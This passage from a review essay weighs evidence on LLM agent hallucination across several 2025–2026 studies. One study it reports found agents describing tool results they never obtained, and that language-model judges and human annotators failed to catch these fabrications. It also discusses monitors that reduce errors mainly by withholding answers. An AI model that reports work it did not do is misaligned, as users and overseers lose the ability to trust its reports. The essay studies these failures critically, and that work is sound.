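Kumar and Rana (2025), in *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents*, make a stronger claim for dividing the reasoning. They argue that many hallucinations occur because a model starts planning before defining the problem. With their prompt, the model first lists the relevant entities, the properties that can change, the possible actions with their conditions and effects, and the constraints. It then writes a plan using only that list.

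For a medication schedule, the list might include each drug, the time of its last dose and the minimum gap between doses. Much of that information would fit in the factual and conceptual layers, so good evidence for this method would also support the layered chain of thought.

The tasks were scheduling medication, planning routes, allocating resources, solving logic puzzles and designing procedures. Kumar and Rana compared their prompt with an ordinary chain of thought and with ReAct, a common method in which an agent alternates between reasoning, acting and observing the result. They used several models, naming ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples, and rated selected outputs themselves:

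| Method | Broken constraints | Unstated assumptions | Structural clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | Medium | Frequent | Low |
| ReAct | Medium to low | Occasional | Medium |
| Model-first reasoning | Low | Rare | High |

This is very weak evidence. Kumar and Rana don't report how many problems they used, how many constraints each plan broke, or which versions of the models they tested. In practice, they knew which method had produced each plan, since a plan that begins with a list of entities is easy to recognize. A method that requires a structured list will also do well on "structural clarity" almost automatically.

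The controls are weak too. The model-first prompt included an instruction to make sure that every action respected the constraints, which was one of the things rated. A fair comparison would add the same instruction to the other prompts and allow equally long answers. Kumar and Rana write in their abstract that ablation studies confirm the value of separating the two phases, but they report no such studies. The idea remains plausible, especially for problems with many constraints, but the experiment doesn't show that it works.

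A small study of an AI teaching assistant gives better evidence on a related question. Dass, Bowlin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Procedural Skill Explanations via Constrained Generation*, built models of the procedures taught in an AI course. Each has a part for goals, a part for the steps that achieve them, and a part for the relevant concepts. GPT-4o-mini answered 20 questions under four conditions, and an expert who had built the procedure model for that skill judged the answers:

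| What GPT-4o-mini received | Fully correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Passages from course transcripts | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| A basic procedure model | 13 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| A more detailed procedure model | 13 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

The detailed version spelled out the conditions for moving from one step to the next and how each goal divides into smaller ones. The expert rated its explanations somewhat better organized, but they were correct no more often. The larger improvement came from giving GPT-4o-mini a description of the procedure that people had already worked out. An agent that writes its own layers has no such description. With only 20 questions, even the difference between 7 and 13 correct answers could be due to chance.

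### Finding the step that went wrong

Dividing the work into steps should at least make it easier to find the source of an error. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 693 recorded runs by text and tool-using agents, 443 of which contained a hallucination. Thirteen models had to identify the first step responsible for the wrong result.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding the faulty step 41.1% of the time, compared with 8.7% by guessing. Five commercial models from 2025 averaged 54.9% for errors in reasoning but 11.6% for errors in using tools, such as a missing call or a wrong argument. People found the tool tasks relatively easy. The annotators chose the same step in 85.4% of those runs before discussing their disagreements, more than in any other subject area. They had a worked solution to compare with each run, whereas the models were given only the question and the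 run.

The scores probably understate how well these models would do on typical runs, because Liu, Yang and colleagues removed every run on which four models agreed. They later tested two of those four, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Accuracy improved when a model reviewed the run one step at a time and stopped at the first error. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7%, but it used more than three times as many tokens. This is evidence for dividing the review into steps, which a developer can do even if the agent didn't divide its reasoning by knowledge type.

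A record of what an agent's tools returned can be more useful than a careful reading of the agent's account. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) rechecked 33,583 runs on simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. Most of the tools always returned the same result for the same arguments, so a program could recompute the correct result and compare it with the agent's answer.

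In one experiment, Gurram replaced an argument in the agent's first call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5% across 1,085 pairs of runs. When language models judged the same pairs, the estimated increase was only 2.5 points. The judges' reference texts, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", did not include the correct temperature, so the judges accepted plausible answers as correct.

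Human annotators made the same mistake. The three annotators agreed closely with each other, but the program disagreed with their majority on 18 of 85 runs. The recomputed results supported the program in 16 of those cases and the annotators in none. In eight of the 18, the agent had called no tool and had described a plausible result instead. A well-written account can therefore hide a hallucination, and labeling it "factual" could make it look more trustworthy.

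The 13 agents reported tool results without calling a tool in 0% to 42.5% of their runs, depending on the agent. Gurram attributes this largely to the surrounding software, which accepted an action and a final answer in the same reply, then ended the run without carrying out the action. The agents used old models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so these aren't current rates, but a similar software flaw could mislead users of a newer agent.

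Coding agents also make many invalid calls. *StateMirror* (2026) reports 9,595 hallucinated tool calls among about 120,800 actions, or roughly 8%. About four fifths of the runs failed, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. But the count includes only calls that failed or that the software rejected, so it would miss a call that ran successfully on the wrong file.

### Does more reasoning mean more hallucination?

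For newer models, the most detailed rates come from Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*. They tested models in settings where a program knows the true state of the world, including simple grid-based games and logs of real software tasks. The table shows the share of wrong answers for two models released earlier in 2026, both with reasoning switched on:

| What the question requires | GPT-5.5, games | Claude Opus 4.6, games | GPT-5.5, software logs | Claude Opus 4.6, software logs |
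|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a visible value | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.9% | 9.5% |
| Remembering earlier observations | 5.9% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Reasoning about causes and effects | 25.3% | 25.2% | 0.9% | 10.4% |
| Recognizing that the answer is unknown | 0.1% | 3.4% | 23.1% | 39.4% |

These rates don't reflect everyday use, because a model wrote the questions about software logs and the researchers kept only those it rated as difficult. Still, GPT-5.5 almost never misread a value it was given, so a factual layer copied from text should be fairly reliable for a strong model. It erred mostly when predicting what would happen in the games and when answering unanswerable questions about the logs.

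In the software logs, both models did worst on unanswerable questions, which is another reason to add the metacognitive layer that Guo and colleagues left out.

Reasoning had mixed effects. In the games, it reduced Claude Opus 4.6's errors in reading visible values from 3.7% to 1.7% but raised its errors about causes and effects from 20.1% to 25.2%. In chess, GPT-5.5's overall error rate was 48.3% without reasoning and 0.3% with it. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit because models without reasoning had only 256 tokens for their answer. On the software logs, reasoning improved GPT-5.5's overall accuracy, but several settings made it worse at recognizing unanswerable questions.

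Accurate written rules didn't always help either. On one group of game levels, Claude Opus 4.6 gave wrong answers 42.0% of the time with an accurate notice board about the rules, and 28.4% of the time without it. Liu, Gangal and colleagues suggest that written rules can interfere with reasoning from what the model has observed. The agent's own conceptual layer might have a similar effect, but they didn't test that.

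Findings on factual questions are also mixed. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but notes debate over whether this applies to fully trained models. In *PhantomBench* (2026), reasoning models hallucinated more often than other models, but giving them more room to reason did not raise the rate further. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) finds that longer reasoning reduced hallucination in some models and increased it in others. It also notes that a model can hallucinate less simply by declining to answer.

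One reason for the increases may be that longer reasoning doesn't supply missing facts. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) describes cases in which Qwen3 answered a trivia question correctly without reasoning but incorrectly after reasoning. When a model's knowledge is uncertain, generating more text can lead it to confuse similar names or build on a weak association. For a web agent, three layers of reasoning about an unlabeled icon provide no more evidence than one, though hovering over the icon might.

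### Division, added evidence and checking

The clearest reductions in hallucination come from adding evidence or checking the reasoning against it. The repeated KEY1 value and the ready-made procedure models gave the AI model information in a more usable form. The audits reduced the number of unsupported steps, at least by their own measure. The evidence that dividing the reasoning helps by itself is much weaker. Kumar and Rana's comparison can't separate the effect of division from that of the other changes in their prompt, and the more detailed procedure models produced no more correct answers than the basic ones.

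Even a real reduction in hallucination may not carry over to a different setting. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found that small models often choose tools from habit. Llama-3.1-8B picked a wrong or unavailable tool for 22.8% of requests. When they replaced the correct tool with an equivalent one under another name, the rate rose to 50.4%, even though the new name was in the model's list of tools.

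Five existing methods for reducing tool hallucination made this habit stronger. They lowered the error rate by an average of 7.5 points with the original tools but raised it by 2 to 9 points with the renamed ones. Averaged over six versions of the tool list, every method did 0.1 to 2.0 points worse than using no method. That average counts each altered version as much as the original, so the methods could still help a developer whose tools rarely change.

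The layered web agent may have become much better at naming page elements because training taught it to read pages more carefully, or because it learned to expect what pages usually contain. Testing the agent on pages with familiar buttons renamed, such as "Search" changed to "Look up", would help distinguish these explanations.

Qi and colleagues propose detecting when the model's habits conflict with the current tool list, then increasing its attention to the tools' names and descriptions. This method doesn't divide the reasoning, but it lowered the average error rate across the six versions by 23.7 points. They trained the detector on examples with renamed tools, similar to some of the test versions, so it may work less well on other kinds of change. The result still suggests that making a model use evidence it already has can matter more than asking it to write in a different format.

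Checks can also look better than they are if they mainly make an agent give up. Gurram tested a rule-based monitor that withheld suspicious answers. It took about 7 microseconds per run and reduced the share of wrong answers, but mostly by withholding many answers, and it did no better than withholding the same number at random. A test of element checks on a web agent would therefore need to count completed tasks as well as avoided false clicks.
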